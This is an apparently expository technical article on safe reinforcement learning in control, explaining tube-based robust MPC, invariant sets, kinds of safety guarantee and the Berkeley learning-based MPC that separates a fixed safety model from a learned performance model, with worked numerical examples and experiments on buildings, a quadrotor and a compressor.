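# Safe reinforcement learning in control: learning what is safe separately from learning what performs well

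## Constraints, disturbances and what a safety guarantee means

Safe reinforcement learning in control is about controllers that improve from experience on a physical system while keeping it within limits. Reinforcement learning (RL) improves a rule for choosing actions by trial and error, using the rewards or penalties that follow each action. On a real machine, an error can overheat a motor, crash a drone or push a tank past its rated pressure. Control engineering has older methods for keeping a system within limits, but they need a mathematical model of the system and a bound on how wrong that model can be. In one family of methods that combines the two approaches, one part of the controller uses a model or a set of states to determine which actions are safe, and another part learns which of those actions perform well.

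*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) traces the division to two research traditions. Control theory starts from a given model and proves properties under known operating conditions, whereas RL starts from data and adapts readily to new conditions, but without formal guarantees. Research on combining them has grown quickly since, but *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), in an overview of method families, still lists the closed-loop guarantees of model-free RL as "none intrinsic".

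### The control loop

A digital controller works in steps. At each step it measures the state x, which describes the system now, and sets the input u. A disturbance w, which nobody chooses, also acts on the system. A model is a function f that combines the three into the next state, x⁺:

x⁺ = f(x, u, w)

For a heated room, x could be the temperature, u the heater's power and w the draught from a door. Constraints are limits on x and u that must hold at every step. For example, the room must stay between 18 and 24 degrees, and the heater cannot exceed its maximum power. A policy is a rule that maps the current state to an input. A cost assigns a number to each step, such as energy used plus discomfort, and a good policy keeps their sum low.

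RL poses the same task in slightly different notation. A reward replaces the cost, with the sign reversed, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, usually giving later rewards less weight. The practical difference is that an RL algorithm can work without knowing f. It applies inputs, records the states and rewards that follow, and adjusts the policy to favour inputs that led to higher rewards. Many algorithms do this through an action-value function Q(x, u), which estimates the total future reward if the controller applies u in state x and then follows its policy. The estimate is poor for inputs that the controller has rarely tried, so the algorithm has to explore. A common method, ε-greedy exploration, picks a random input with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the input with the highest estimated Q-value.

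Model predictive control (MPC) does need f. At each step, an MPC controller finds the sequence of inputs with the lowest predicted cost over a finite horizon, such as the next ten steps, among those that satisfy the constraints. It applies only the first input, measures the new state and plans again. Many safe learning methods use MPC as a component, mainly because it includes constraints directly in the planning problem.

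A system with one state and one input is enough to show how the safety arguments work:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, with |x| ≤ 1, |u| ≤ 0.3 and |w| ≤ 0.1

Without any input, the state grows by 20% per step, so the system is unstable, like a pole balanced on its end. The input can push back with a force of at most 0.3. The last inequality defines the disturbance set W, which must contain every difference between the model's prediction and what happens, including those caused by model error as well as by wind and sensor noise. Suppose that outside forces contribute at most 0.05 and that the true growth factor lies between 1.15 and 1.25. When |x| ≤ 1, the error in the growth factor shifts the prediction by at most another 0.05, so the total disturbance is at most 0.1. Schoellig and colleagues generalize this to linear systems by including in W both the real noise and the error in the model's matrices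 multiplied by the largest allowed states and inputs. This allows a method with a learned, imperfect model to use proofs from robust control.

### Why satisfying the limits now is not enough

In the worst case, the state is at its limit, x = 1, and the disturbance pushes it outward by 0.1. If the controller applies its strongest correction, u = −0.3, the next state is 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 1. The system is still within its limit, and the controller can repeat this correction indefinitely.

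For a general interval |x| ≤ c and a general disturbance bound w̄, the worst case at the edge stays inside if 1.2c − 0.3 + w̄ ≤ c, which rearranges to

c ≤ (0.3 − w̄)/0.2

With w̄ = 0.1 this gives c = 1, so the controller can keep the state within the constraint from every point that satisfies it, but only because of the numbers chosen. With w̄ = 0.2, c falls to 0.5, although the constraint is still |x| ≤ 1. Under this larger disturbance, x = 0.8 satisfies the constraint, but the worst disturbance drives the state to 0.86, then 0.932, then 1.018, even with full counter-effort. No policy can prevent this violation once the state is at 0.8, so the mistake was to let it get there. If w̄ exceeds 0.25, no interval works, because a single disturbance can move the state from zero to a point from which the input cannot bring it back.

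An invariant set is a set of states, all within the constraints, in which the controller can keep the system forever under any allowed disturbances. *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control* (Raković and Mayne, 2005) uses two versions of this definition. A set is robust control invariant if, for every state in it, some allowed input keeps the next state in the set for all w in W. It is robust positively invariant if one particular policy achieves this. In the example, the interval |x| ≤ 1 is robust control invariant. Under the rule u = −0.7x, the largest invariant interval is much smaller, because the required input exceeds the available 0.3 once |x| exceeds 0.43.

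The invariant set also determines which inputs a learning controller can safely try at each state. With w̄ = 0.1 and |x| ≤ 0.5, every input between −0.3 and 0.3 is safe, because even the worst combination of state, input and disturbance puts the next state at 1, the edge of the set. At x = 0.75 the input can no longer be positive, and at x = 1 the only safe input is −0.3.

In one dimension, these calculations are simple arithmetic. For larger systems, the standard way to find the largest safe set is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which computes a value at every point of a grid over the states. Schoellig and colleagues note that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. An MPC controller can instead use a small invariant set that is easy to compute, as long as it always has a plan that leads there.

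### Robust MPC and the tube

An ordinary MPC plan follows the disturbance-free model z⁺ = 1.2z + v, where z is the planned state and v is the planned input. Disturbances make the real state drift away from z, so the plan has to leave room for the drift. In robust MPC, the plan satisfies the constraints for every disturbance in W.

The brute-force approach checks the plan against every sequence of extreme disturbances. With two extremes per step and a horizon of 20 steps, there are over a million sequences. Using a single worst-case margin around the plan takes less computation, but without feedback the margin grows rapidly because the system multiplies each past error by 1.2 at every step. After seven steps the possible error is larger than 1, and no plan can satisfy the constraints.

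The remedy is to plan on the assumption that the controller will correct errors as they appear. The applied input is

u = v − 0.7(x − z)

which is the rule u = −0.7x, applied to the deviation from the plan. Subtracting the planned system from the real one gives the dynamics of the error e = x − z:

e⁺ = 1.2e − 0.7e + w = 0.5e + w

The error now halves at each step, and a new disturbance then adds at most 0.1. The largest possible error is 0.1 after one step, 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15 after two and 0.175 after three, and it approaches 0.2. The tube is the band within 0.2 of the planned trajectory, and it contains every trajectory the disturbances could produce.

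Constraint tightening means setting stricter limits on the plan than on the real system, to leave room for errors and their correction. If the real state must stay within 1 and may differ from the plan by up to 0.2, the plan must stay within 0.8. Correcting an error of 0.2 takes 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 of the 0.3 input limit, which leaves 0.16 for the plan.

| Steps ahead | Largest error without feedback | Largest error with feedback | Limit on planned state | Limit on planned input |
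|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.195 |
| 3 | 0.364 | 0.175 | 0.825 | 0.178 |
| 4 | 0.537 | 0.188 | 0.813 | 0.169 |
| Far ahead | no bound | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

The last row shows how robustness limits performance. Even if the system runs best near x = 1, a long-range plan cannot aim beyond 0.8. With a disturbance bound of 0.05, the state and input limits would be 0.9 and 0.23. With a bound of 0.2, they would be 0.6 and 0.02, leaving the plan almost no input. An overcautious W therefore directly reduces performance, which is the reason to learn the uncertainty from data instead of fixing it at the start.

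The size of the tube also depends on the feedback gain. The example uses −0.7 to keep the arithmetic simple, but −1.2 would be better because it would cancel each error in one step, hold the tube at 0.1 and leave limits of 0.9 and 0.18. Raković and Mayne compute the feedback by an optimisation that balances how much the tube tightens the state limits against how much it tightens the input limits. Real machines often correct errors more slowly than the example does. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) applies constraint tightening to a two-wheeled inverted pendulum with the same kind of recursion, but 81.5% of the error margin carries over to the next step, compared with half in the example. The pendulum's tube therefore levels off at about 5.4 times its first width, compared with twice in the example.

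### The terminal set and recursive feasibility

A plan covers a finite number of steps, so the controller needs another way to ensure safety after the last one. In the example with the larger disturbance bound of 0.2, a planner that looks one step ahead finds an acceptable plan from x = 0.75. Applying −0.3 brings the state to 0.6 without a disturbance and to at most 0.8 with one. But 0.75 lies outside the defensible interval of 0.5, so disturbances within the bound can eventually force the system to violate its constraints, whatever the controller does. The planner detects this only when no acceptable plan is left.

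The standard solution is to require every plan to end in a terminal set, which is an invariant set. With the original bound of 0.1, the planned state can finish anywhere in |z| ≤ 0.16/0.7, or about 0.229. From there, the rule v = −0.7z halves the planned state at each step and needs at most the 0.16 of input left after tightening.

With the terminal set, one can prove recursive feasibility, which means that if the planning problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. The proof constructs the next solution from the current one.

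Suppose a plan exists and the controller applies its first input. The disturbance then moves the state off the prediction by some w of at most 0.1. The new plan can reuse the remaining steps of the old one, with the feedback's correction for w added and one more step appended that uses the terminal rule. The correction shifts the reused states by up to 0.1, then 0.05, then 0.025. But each planned state is now one step closer, so its tube is narrower and its limit is looser by the same amounts. For example, a planned state that was two steps ahead had to stay within 0.85. It is now one step ahead, its limit is 0.9, and the correction has moved it by at most 0.05. The appended step is safe because the terminal set is invariant. The new problem therefore has at least one solution, and the same construction works at every later step.

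The planner does not have to use this fallback plan. The plan only has to exist, so that the search for a better one always has at least one plan to return.

Mayne, Seron and Raković (2005), in *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances*, introduced a variant in which the plan may start from any z whose tube contains the measured state. Raković and Mayne build on it with a tube of constant width, and the problem their controller solves online is only marginally harder than that of ordinary MPC. In the running example, both variants cover nearly the same states. A horizon of five steps gives a solution for every |x| up to about 0.77, a horizon of ten gives one up to about 0.91, and longer horizons extend this range towards the full interval, |x| ≤ 1. With a short horizon, the controller therefore finds no solution for some states from which it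 could keep the system safe.

For learning, the most important feature of the feasibility proof is that it does not use the cost. It uses only the model, W, the limits and the terminal set, so the constraints would still hold even if the cost changed arbitrarily at every step. However, to prove that the state also settles near its target, Raković and Mayne need a further condition that ties the terminal set to the cost.

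### Three strengths of promise

Brunke and colleagues sort safety guarantees into three levels. At the strongest level, which this report calls robust, the constraints hold at every step for every disturbance sequence in W. Invariant sets and tubes provide this guarantee, which has no failure rate as long as the disturbances stay in W.

A safety proof that assumes the disturbance stays within a bound can be weaker than it looks. Suppose the disturbance follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05, and an engineer sets the bound at two standard deviations, 0.1. The probability that the disturbance stays within the bound is about 95% at a given step, but only about 1% over 100 independent steps. Exceeding the bound does not necessarily violate a constraint, since the state is usually some distance from its limit, but the proof no longer applies from that moment.

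A probabilistic guarantee allows for this by requiring the constraints to hold with at least a stated probability p. Brunke and colleagues apply p to each constraint at each time step. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) is stricter and requires all constraints to hold together at every step of the run with probability p. As the bell-curve numbers show, 95% per step can mean next to nothing for a whole run, so two papers that both report "95% safety" may offer very different levels of protection.

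The weakest promise concerns an average. A constrained Markov decision process gives each step a violation cost c, next to the ordinary cost, and requires that the expected total stay within a budget d:

E[Σ c(x, u)] ≤ d

Suppose c counts violations and the budget is an average of 0.1 per run. A policy that behaves perfectly in 99 runs and breaks the limit ten times in the hundredth meets this budget exactly. A small budget still limits how many runs can contain a violation. Each such run has a count of at least 1, so here at most 10% of runs can contain one. This bound no longer follows if c measures the depth of a violation or if discounting reduces the weight of later ones, and both are common. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) makes a related point, that methods of this type often struggle to bound the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state because they control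 it only indirectly, through the average. Its alternative learns a function that steers the policy away from unsafe regions. This did better in simulation, but it offers no deterministic guarantee in an unknown random environment either.

Whether to use hard or soft constraints depends on how much damage a violation would do. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation would be catastrophic, such as a collision or a breach of a power grid's voltage limits. It recommends soft constraints where the limits express preferences, where the system recovers easily, or where exploration takes place in a simulator. Hard constraints require an accurate model. They also require a tolerance for conservative behaviour, which people who want hard constraints everywhere tend to overlook.

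### Why a penalty does not protect a system during learning

The easiest way to get an RL algorithm to respect a limit is to subtract a large penalty from the reward whenever the system crosses it. This often produces a well-behaved policy in the end, but it gives no robust guarantee while the algorithm is learning.

A penalty changes the policy through data, and the data about a violation come from violations (or from a simulator or model that can stand in for them). Suppose an untrained algorithm starts the running example at x = 0 and picks either u = 0.3 or u = −0.3 at random. Even without any disturbance, three equal choices in a row take the state to 0.3, 0.66 and 1.09, or their negatives. The chance of this is one in four whether the penalty is 10 or 10 million, because the penalty has not yet affected the policy. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement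 Learning* (2024) states more generally that methods with soft constraints do not alter the actions during exploration, and aim for a policy that eventually satisfies the constraints.

With a finite penalty, even a fully trained policy may violate a constraint if doing so improves performance enough. Suppose each violation incurs a penalty of 100 and running close to the limit causes one violation per 1,000 steps. The penalty then averages 0.1 per step. If running close to the limit improves performance by more than 0.1 per step, the optimal policy does so and accepts the violations. Raising the penalty discourages violations, but it also makes the policy unnecessarily conservative, and finding a good value takes more trials.

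Penalties can enforce constraints when the solver already has a model of the problem. MPC designers routinely replace hard limits with penalties so that the planner always returns an answer, and Schoellig and colleagues point out that for convex problems a sufficiently large linear penalty is exact, meaning that the penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained one whenever the constraints can hold. But exactness only describes the solution, and an RL algorithm that learns on the machine has neither the model nor the solution until late in the process, while the machine has to survive until then.

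### Enforcing constraints from one source, improving the cost from another

The 2016 research agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* brought the issue to a wider audience. It listed safe exploration, meaning trying inputs to learn from them without violating constraints, as an open AI safety problem, and mentioned separate safety and performance functions among the possible approaches.

In control, the constraints come from a model with an error bound and the invariant sets and tubes derived from it. The cost is improved using a separate source, such as an RL algorithm, a second and more accurate model, or measured energy bills. In the running example, the numbers 1.2, 0.3 and 0.1 determine which inputs are safe in each state. Within |x| ≤ 0.5, the controller can then learn from data, by trial and error, which of the safe inputs perform best, because none of them can break the limit.

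A bad estimate of the cost then makes the system run badly but within its limits, whereas a wrong W voids the guarantee, however good the cost estimate is. Anyone certifying such a controller can therefore concentrate on the part the safety argument depends on and allow the other part to change as often as needed.

Wabersich and Zeilinger also argue that keeping a system safe is generally easier than controlling it well, so it makes sense to solve the safety problem rigorously and leave performance to learning. They add that a safety certificate for one policy usually applies to only one task, whereas a separate safety component can stay in place when the task changes. They separate the two with a safety filter, which passes a proposed input if it is safe and otherwise replaces it. The other main option is to let the learning algorithm adjust the cost inside a robust MPC.

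In *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems*, Kungurtsev, Di Frenna and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that separation is the only way. They say strategies that remain within RL may dramatically lower the probability of harm but are "fundamentally insufficient", and that comprehensive guarantees must come from outside probabilistic learning, from scientific models of the system. This seems right about RL if "guarantee" means the robust kind, but it overstates how far scientific models avoid learning from data. Someone has to choose the 0.1 in |w| ≤ 0.1, and in practice they do so by looking at measurements, fitting a model and adding a margin, which is also inductive inference. Physics narrows down the form of the model but rarely gives the size of its error. Safety still depends on data, but separation moves that dependence from the policy, where it is hard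 to inspect, to a bound that an engineer can write down, test and widen. A controller that shrinks its own W while running depends on data as much for its safety as for its performance.

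## Two models in one controller: the Berkeley learning-based MPC

Learning-based MPC, an early design that separates safety from performance inside a single controller, came from the University of California, Berkeley. Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues described it in *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (2011), which *Automatica* published in 2013. They argue that safety and performance "can be decoupled under reasonable conditions" if the controller keeps two models of the same machine. The controller uses a fixed model with an error bound to determine which plans are safe. It then uses a second model, which statistical methods correct while the machine runs, to choose the safe plan with the best predicted performance.

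### The two models and the optimisation

The real system follows

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + g(x, u)

where A and B are known matrices and g is everything the linear part leaves out. The designer does not need to know g, only that its value lies in the disturbance set W for every allowed state and input. The safety model drops g and treats it as a disturbance. The learned model replaces it with an estimate O(x, u), which Aswani and colleagues call the oracle, after the black boxes of theoretical computer science that return answers by unspecified means. The oracle can be a least-squares fit, a neural network or anything else that gives the solver a value and a gradient at the points it evaluates.

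Let zᵢ be the safety model's prediction i steps ahead, ẑᵢ the learned model's prediction and vᵢ the planned input. With a horizon of n steps, the planner minimises

cost(ẑ₀, …, ẑₙ, v₀, …, vₙ₋₁)

subject to these conditions:

| Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|
| ẑ₀ = z₀ = x | Both predictions start at the measured state |
| ẑᵢ₊₁ = Aẑᵢ + Bvᵢ + O(ẑᵢ, vᵢ) | The learned model supplies the states for the cost |
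| zᵢ₊₁ = Azᵢ + Bvᵢ | The safety model supplies the states for the constraints, using the same inputs |
| vᵢ = Kzᵢ + cᵢ | The planner chooses adjustments cᵢ to a fixed feedback rule |
| zᵢ ∈ X ⊖ Rᵢ and vᵢ ∈ U ⊖ KRᵢ | The plan obeys limits that leave room for the tube |
| zₙ ∈ Ω ⊖ Rₙ | The plan ends in the terminal set, again with room for the tube |

X and U are the allowed states and inputs, and Ω is a terminal set that is invariant under the rule u = Kx. Rᵢ is the tube after i steps:

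Rᵢ = W ⊕ (A + BK)W ⊕ … ⊕ (A + BK)ⁱ⁻¹W

The symbol ⊕ adds every element of one set to every element of another, and X ⊖ Rᵢ contains the points from which no element of Rᵢ leads out of X. In the running example, A + BK is 0.5 and Ω is the interval |x| ≤ 0.43. The full version also optimises a parameter that selects the steady state at which the terminal rule holds the system, which lets the controller start from more states. (The preprint's formula tightens state i + 1 by Rᵢ, which would leave the first predicted state with no margin at all. This looks like a misprint, since the proof uses Rᵢ₊₁.)

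The constraints apply only to z, while the cost uses the predicted states ẑ. Suppose a constant push of 0.05 acts on the running example, and the planner aims for a next state of zero. Using only the safety model, it applies u = −1.2x, and the state settles at 0.05. Once the oracle has learned the push, the planner applies u = −1.2x − 0.05, and the state settles at zero. The safety model wrongly predicts −0.05 for this input, but that is well within the one-step limit of 0.9, so the plan satisfies the constraints.

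### Why the oracle cannot break the constraints

Theorem 1 of the paper has two parts. If the planner has a plan that meets the conditions, then after it applies the first input, (a) such a plan also exists at the next state and (b) the next state satisfies the constraints. The proof is the shifted-plan argument that robust MPC uses for recursive feasibility, written in sets:

1. The real next state is x⁺ = z₁ + g(x, v₀), because the safety model omits only g. The plan puts z₁ in X ⊖ W, and g lies in W, so x⁺ lies in X. This proves part (b).
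2. For part (a), take the old adjustments c₁, …, cₙ₋₁ and append a zero. As in the earlier proof, g shifts each reused state by no more than its limit loosens, because the shift (A + BK)ⁱg lies in (A + BK)ⁱW, the piece by which Rᵢ₊₁ exceeds Rᵢ. The reused states and inputs therefore still meet their limits.
3. The new plan's state n − 1 lies in Ω ⊖ Rₙ₋₁. There the appended zero means applying u = Kz, which respects the input limits everywhere in Ω. Since Ω is invariant for every disturbance in W, the rule maps Ω into Ω ⊖ W. The final state therefore lies in Ω ⊖ W ⊖ (A + BK)Rₙ₋₁, which equals Ω ⊖ Rₙ.

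None of these steps involves the oracle. The oracle affects which plan the controller selects and, through the input, the value of g, but the argument holds for every plan that meets the conditions, and W bounds g for every allowed state and input. The argument therefore still holds if the oracle is wrong, or if a completely different one replaces it between two time steps.

The solver does not have to find the best plan to keep the system safe. With a nonlinear oracle, the optimisation is usually non-convex, so the solver may stop at a poor solution or run out of time. The constraints stay linear whatever the oracle is, so a linear program can still find a safe plan.

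Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2021), in *Regret Analysis of Learning-Based MPC with Partially-Unknown Cost Function*, illustrate the same point with a simpler variant. They require the first predicted state to lie in Ω ⊖ W, so the real next state lies in Ω, where a safe input always exists. They note that the estimates used at successive steps need not be related. Their variant also learns part of the cost function, such as how much a building's occupants value comfort over energy savings, and they bound the reward lost to learning.

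In the running example, the same argument works with the whole interval |x| ≤ 1 as the invariant set, and the safety check becomes

|1.2x + u| ≤ 0.9

Now suppose the oracle fails badly and estimates a constant push of 2, when the real push is 0.05. A planner that looks one step ahead and wants the next state to be zero then behaves as follows:

| Step | State | Input that would cancel the imagined push | Safe inputs | Input applied | Next state |
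|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2.00 | −0.30 to 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| 1 | −0.25 | −1.70 | −0.30 to 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.55 |
| 2 | −0.55 | −1.34 | −0.24 to 0.30 | −0.24 | −0.85 |
| 3 | −0.85 | −0.98 | 0.12 to 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.85 |

The system comes to rest at −0.85, far from its target but within its limit. Even the worst disturbance in W would take it only to −1. With the input limit but no safety check, the state would have gone from −0.55 to −0.91 and then to −1.34.

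### Why the tube surrounds the worse model

Aswani and colleagues do not build the tube around the learned model, even though it is usually the more accurate of the two, because doing so would increase the worst-case error. Suppose the oracle can return any value in a set P. Since the real g can be anywhere in W, the gap between the learned model and the real system can be as large as W ⊕ P, and the planner would have to tighten its limits by that larger set. If the oracle in the running example ranges over ±0.1, like the disturbance, the possible error doubles to 0.2. A bound of that size leaves a long-range plan almost no input, as the tube calculation showed.

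This calculation does not depend on how accurate the oracle is. With a proof that the learned model's error stays below 0.03, a designer could tighten the limits by less than the safety model requires. Aswani and colleagues want a deterministic guarantee, and they assume that no such proof is available because statistical estimates converge only in a probabilistic sense.

Safety then depends entirely on W. They call the assumption of a bound unrestrictive in practice, because any continuous g is bounded when the states and inputs are. This shows that a bound exists, but the proof holds only if the designer has a valid one. They suggest computing it from the residual errors of a fitted model, for example, but residuals only describe the states and inputs in the data, and g may be larger elsewhere. Lei, Siriya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic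 Guarantees*, raise a similar problem about controllers that start from a set of possible models. The set "must itself be justified", from prior knowledge or finite data, and this is especially hard when the data come from an unstable or poorly controlled system.

### Settling at the target

A corollary of Theorem 1 calls the controlled system stable, but only in the sense that its state stays bounded. The system stuck at −0.85 is stable in this sense. Engineers usually want more, namely that the state approaches its target x* and stays near it. Theorem 2 covers this with a property called robust asymptotic stability:

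|xₖ − x*| ≤ β(|x₀ − x*|, k) + ε

Here β shrinks to zero as the number of steps k grows, and ε is a remaining error that can be made as small as desired by requiring small enough disturbances.

The theorem requires several conditions beyond those of Theorem 1. The cost must be continuous, strictly convex and the same at every step. Linear MPC, the same controller without an oracle, must have a continuous Lyapunov function on the undisturbed safety model. A Lyapunov function is an energy-like measure of distance from the target that decreases at every step. Aswani and colleagues show that a standard quadratic tracking cost with suitable weights meets this condition. The oracle must also be continuous, and its output must never exceed some bound δ.

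The proof compares the learning controller's input with the one linear MPC would apply in the same state, and treats the difference as another disturbance. Under these conditions, a small change in the oracle changes the best input only slightly, so a small enough oracle adds only a small disturbance, which linear MPC can tolerate.

The weakness is that the theorem gives no value for δ. It guarantees good behaviour when the learned corrections are small, but learning is most useful when they are large. *Practical Comparison of Optimization Algorithms for Learning-Based MPC with Linear Models*, a later paper by Aswani, Bouffard and colleagues (2014), states that the method's stability and robustness do not depend on the statistical method. That holds for constraint satisfaction and bounded states, but Theorem 2 does restrict the oracle. The same paper uses a simplified version of the controller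 on a quadrotor, a helicopter with four propellers. This version keeps the constraint guarantee, but the paper notes that robust asymptotic stability "still needs to be checked".

### Matching a controller that knows the true model

Ideally, the controller would eventually act like an MPC controller that knows g. Aswani and colleagues prove that its inputs converge in probability to those of such a controller if the oracle can represent g and the data contain enough excitation, meaning variation in the states and inputs.

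A controller that works well tends to produce little excitation. Suppose the true error in the running example is g = 0.05x + 0.05, and the controller holds the state at 0.2. The safety model is off by 0.06 at every step. A constant push of 0.06 with no error in the growth factor would fit these data equally well. If the target later moves to −0.5, the constant push still predicts an error of 0.06, but the true error is 0.025. More data from x = 0.2 would not reveal the mistake. The paper leaves open how to plan trajectories that guarantee enough excitation, although engineers can check afterwards whether the data had enough.

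The convergence results cover two kinds of oracle. A parametric oracle has a fixed formula with unknown coefficients, such as corrections to the entries of A and B, and least squares can estimate them. A nonparametric oracle assumes no formula. Aswani and colleagues designed one that averages past errors:

O(x, u) = Σ Yⱼκⱼ / (λ + Σ κⱼ)

Yⱼ is the safety model's error at an earlier step j. The weight κⱼ is larger the closer that step's state and input were to (x, u), and is zero beyond a certain distance. The small positive constant λ pulls the estimate towards zero, so where there are no nearby data the learned model reduces to the safety model. The estimate is always a weighted average of zero and past errors, all of which lie in W, so it lies in W too. It is therefore bounded, as Theorem 2 requires, though the bound may be larger than δ.

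Convergence is hard to prove because the controller applies the minimiser of a cost function that changes whenever the oracle does. A sequence of functions can converge at every point without their minimisers approaching a minimiser of the limit. For example, a deep dip can narrow and move so that every fixed point eventually lies outside it. The proofs therefore use epi-convergence instead of pointwise convergence, which means the whole region above the graph must converge.

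For the nonparametric oracle, excitation means that the data cover all allowed states and inputs, with gaps that shrink to zero. Aswani and colleagues conjecture that the gaps shrink with the number of samples N as N^(−1/d), where d is the number of states and inputs together. Their quadrotor model has ten states and three inputs, so halving the gaps would take 2¹³, or about 8,000, times as much data.

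Taken literally, the theorem's condition also cannot be met by a system that always stays safe. In the running example, applying u = 0.3 at x = 1 drives the state to about 1.5, so a controller that respects the constraints can never collect data at that state and input. Covering the states and inputs that a good controller uses may well be enough, but the theorem does not establish this.

The controller must also measure every state. *Statistical Results on Filtering and Epi-convergence for Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2012) proves that if some states are unmeasured and the model error can include an arbitrary constant, no filter can recover both the states and the error. Suppose a thermostat measures the temperature of the air in a room but not of the walls. Warmer walls combined with a constant heat loss from the air and the walls can produce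 the same readings as cooler walls with no loss. A designer who knows more about the structure of the error can sometimes get around this limit.

### Experiments in buildings, in flight and in simulation

The experiments date from 2011 to 2014, and most of them measured performance. *Reducing Transient and Steady State Electricity Consumption in HVAC* (Aswani, Master and colleagues, 2012) describes the first testbed, a single room with a single-stage heat-pump air conditioner, a type common in homes. The controller learned the heat coming from people, equipment and sunlight using only the thermostat's temperature readings. It used up to 30% less energy than the existing thermostat control on warm days and up to 70% less on cooler days. These figures compare measured consumption with simulations of other controllers under the same weather and occupancy, so their accuracy depends on the simulation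 model.

The second testbed was the seven floors of offices, classrooms and other general space in a 141,000-square-foot campus building. Aswani, Master and colleagues (2012), in *Energy-Efficient Building HVAC Control Using Hybrid System LBMPC*, controlled only the temperature of the air that the central units supplied, choosing among three settings. The controller ran every 15 minutes and planned four hours ahead. It held the setting constant within each hour of the plan, which left 3⁴ = 81 possible plans, and a desktop computer could evaluate all of them in under a second. The oracle simply added the difference between each zone's measured and predicted temperatures to the model's predictions for the next four hours.

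The controller ran for 8 days and, after adjusting for outdoor temperature, used 1.53 MWh less energy per day than the manufacturer's default controller did over 22 days (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 2.07 MWh, p = 0.002). There was no statistically significant difference in comfort. The energy meters also covered a nanofabrication laboratory that the controller did not control, so the result can't be converted into a percentage saving for the controlled space.

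This is good evidence that a crude correction to a crude model can save energy, but it does not test Theorem 1. The planner kept the safety model's predicted temperatures between 66 and 78 °F, but the published optimisation does not tighten these limits for disturbances. An uncomfortable office is also a much less serious failure than the ones the theory is meant to prevent.

The quadrotor experiments come closer to a safety test. An extended Kalman filter, which updates estimates after every measurement, corrected the entries of the A and B matrices during flight. The learning controller overshot its targets less and settled faster than linear MPC. It also compensated for ground effect, the change in lift that makes flying close to the floor difficult, and caught ping-pong balls thrown by a person. Aswani and colleagues then tested the situation in the table above on real hardware. They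 deliberately made the filter unstable so that it learned a wrong model, and the controller still kept the quadrotor from crashing into the ground. Their summary doesn't give the number of trials, so this demonstration provides little evidence about the failure rate.

At the time, a quadrotor's onboard computer could run both models, but only with short horizons. The quadrotor model used a step of 25 ms. In simulations on the same type of computer, solving the optimisation took an average of 20 ms for a horizon of ten steps and 30 ms, longer than one step, for fifteen. Aswani and colleagues used a linear oracle, which keeps the optimisation a convex quadratic program, and a solver written for this problem.

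Aswani and colleagues tested the controller on a nonlinear system, the compressor of a jet engine, but only in simulation. Under some conditions the air flow in a compressor starts to oscillate, which is called surge and can damage the engine. They linearised a standard four-state model around an operating point and used the averaging oracle to learn the dynamics that the linear model left out. Starting from a disturbed state, the learning controller reached the operating point faster than linear MPC and performed as well as nonlinear MPC, which had the true equations.

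| Controller | Knows the nonlinear equations | Computation per step |
|---|---|---|
| Linear MPC | No | 0.3 s |
| Learning-based MPC | No, learns a correction | 0.9 s |
| Nonlinear MPC | Yes | 0.4 s |

Learning therefore took more than twice as long per step as using the right equations. Aswani and colleagues reply that the engineer does not have to model the nonlinearities. In this example, that was true only for the learning side, because they derived W, which the safety side needs, from the true nonlinear equations, with a small margin chosen by judgement. An engineer who did not know a machine's equations would need another way to obtain W.

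### Caution that never decreases

The main objection to the design is that only the learned model improves. The safety model, W and the margins stay fixed. In the running example with a constant push of 0.05, a controller with an exact model of the push could hold the state at −1. The two-model controller cannot go below −0.85 even with a perfect oracle, and the state ended up at that same value with the broken oracle.

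Aswani and colleagues knew of adaptive controllers that relax their constraints as the model improves. They chose not to do this because a learned model may describe the real system poorly, in which case performance can be arbitrarily bad. Keeping the constraints on the fixed model protects against that. In the case of the quadrotor with the unstable filter, a controller that had relaxed its limits based on the filter's output could have lost its protection just when it needed it.

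This is a good reason not to trust an unverified oracle, but it doesn't rule out shrinking W when the data justify a smaller bound. How much the fixed bound limits performance depends on where the system runs best. An office is most comfortable in the middle of its temperature range, so wide margins have little effect there. A compressor or a chemical process often performs best close to a limit, so wide margins can prevent much of the improvement that learning could bring.

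Much later research instead updates the safety model from data. *Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* (2023) and *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC* (2025) both learn the disturbance set while the controller runs, because a fixed set can be overly conservative. In the 2026 overview by Schoellig and colleagues, methods that learn a dynamics model typically also estimate its error, which the controller can use to set its safety margins.

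*Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance* (2026) combines MPC with a model-free feedback controller that keeps the tracking error within a prescribed band. A general learning component uses past data to improve the MPC model, and it can either fine-tune a detailed model or start with unknown dynamics. As with the Berkeley oracle, the safety guarantee does not depend on this learning, but it comes from the model-free controller instead of a fixed linear model.

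*Safety-Aware Performance Boosting for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2026) argues that combining safety, stability and performance in a single online optimisation can be conservative. It proposes a learned controller for performance, followed by a separate safety filter that corrects unsafe inputs. The Berkeley planner, by contrast, optimises performance subject to the safety limits, so it can prepare for a limit several steps before reaching it.

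## Shrinking the set of possible models: adaptive robust MPC

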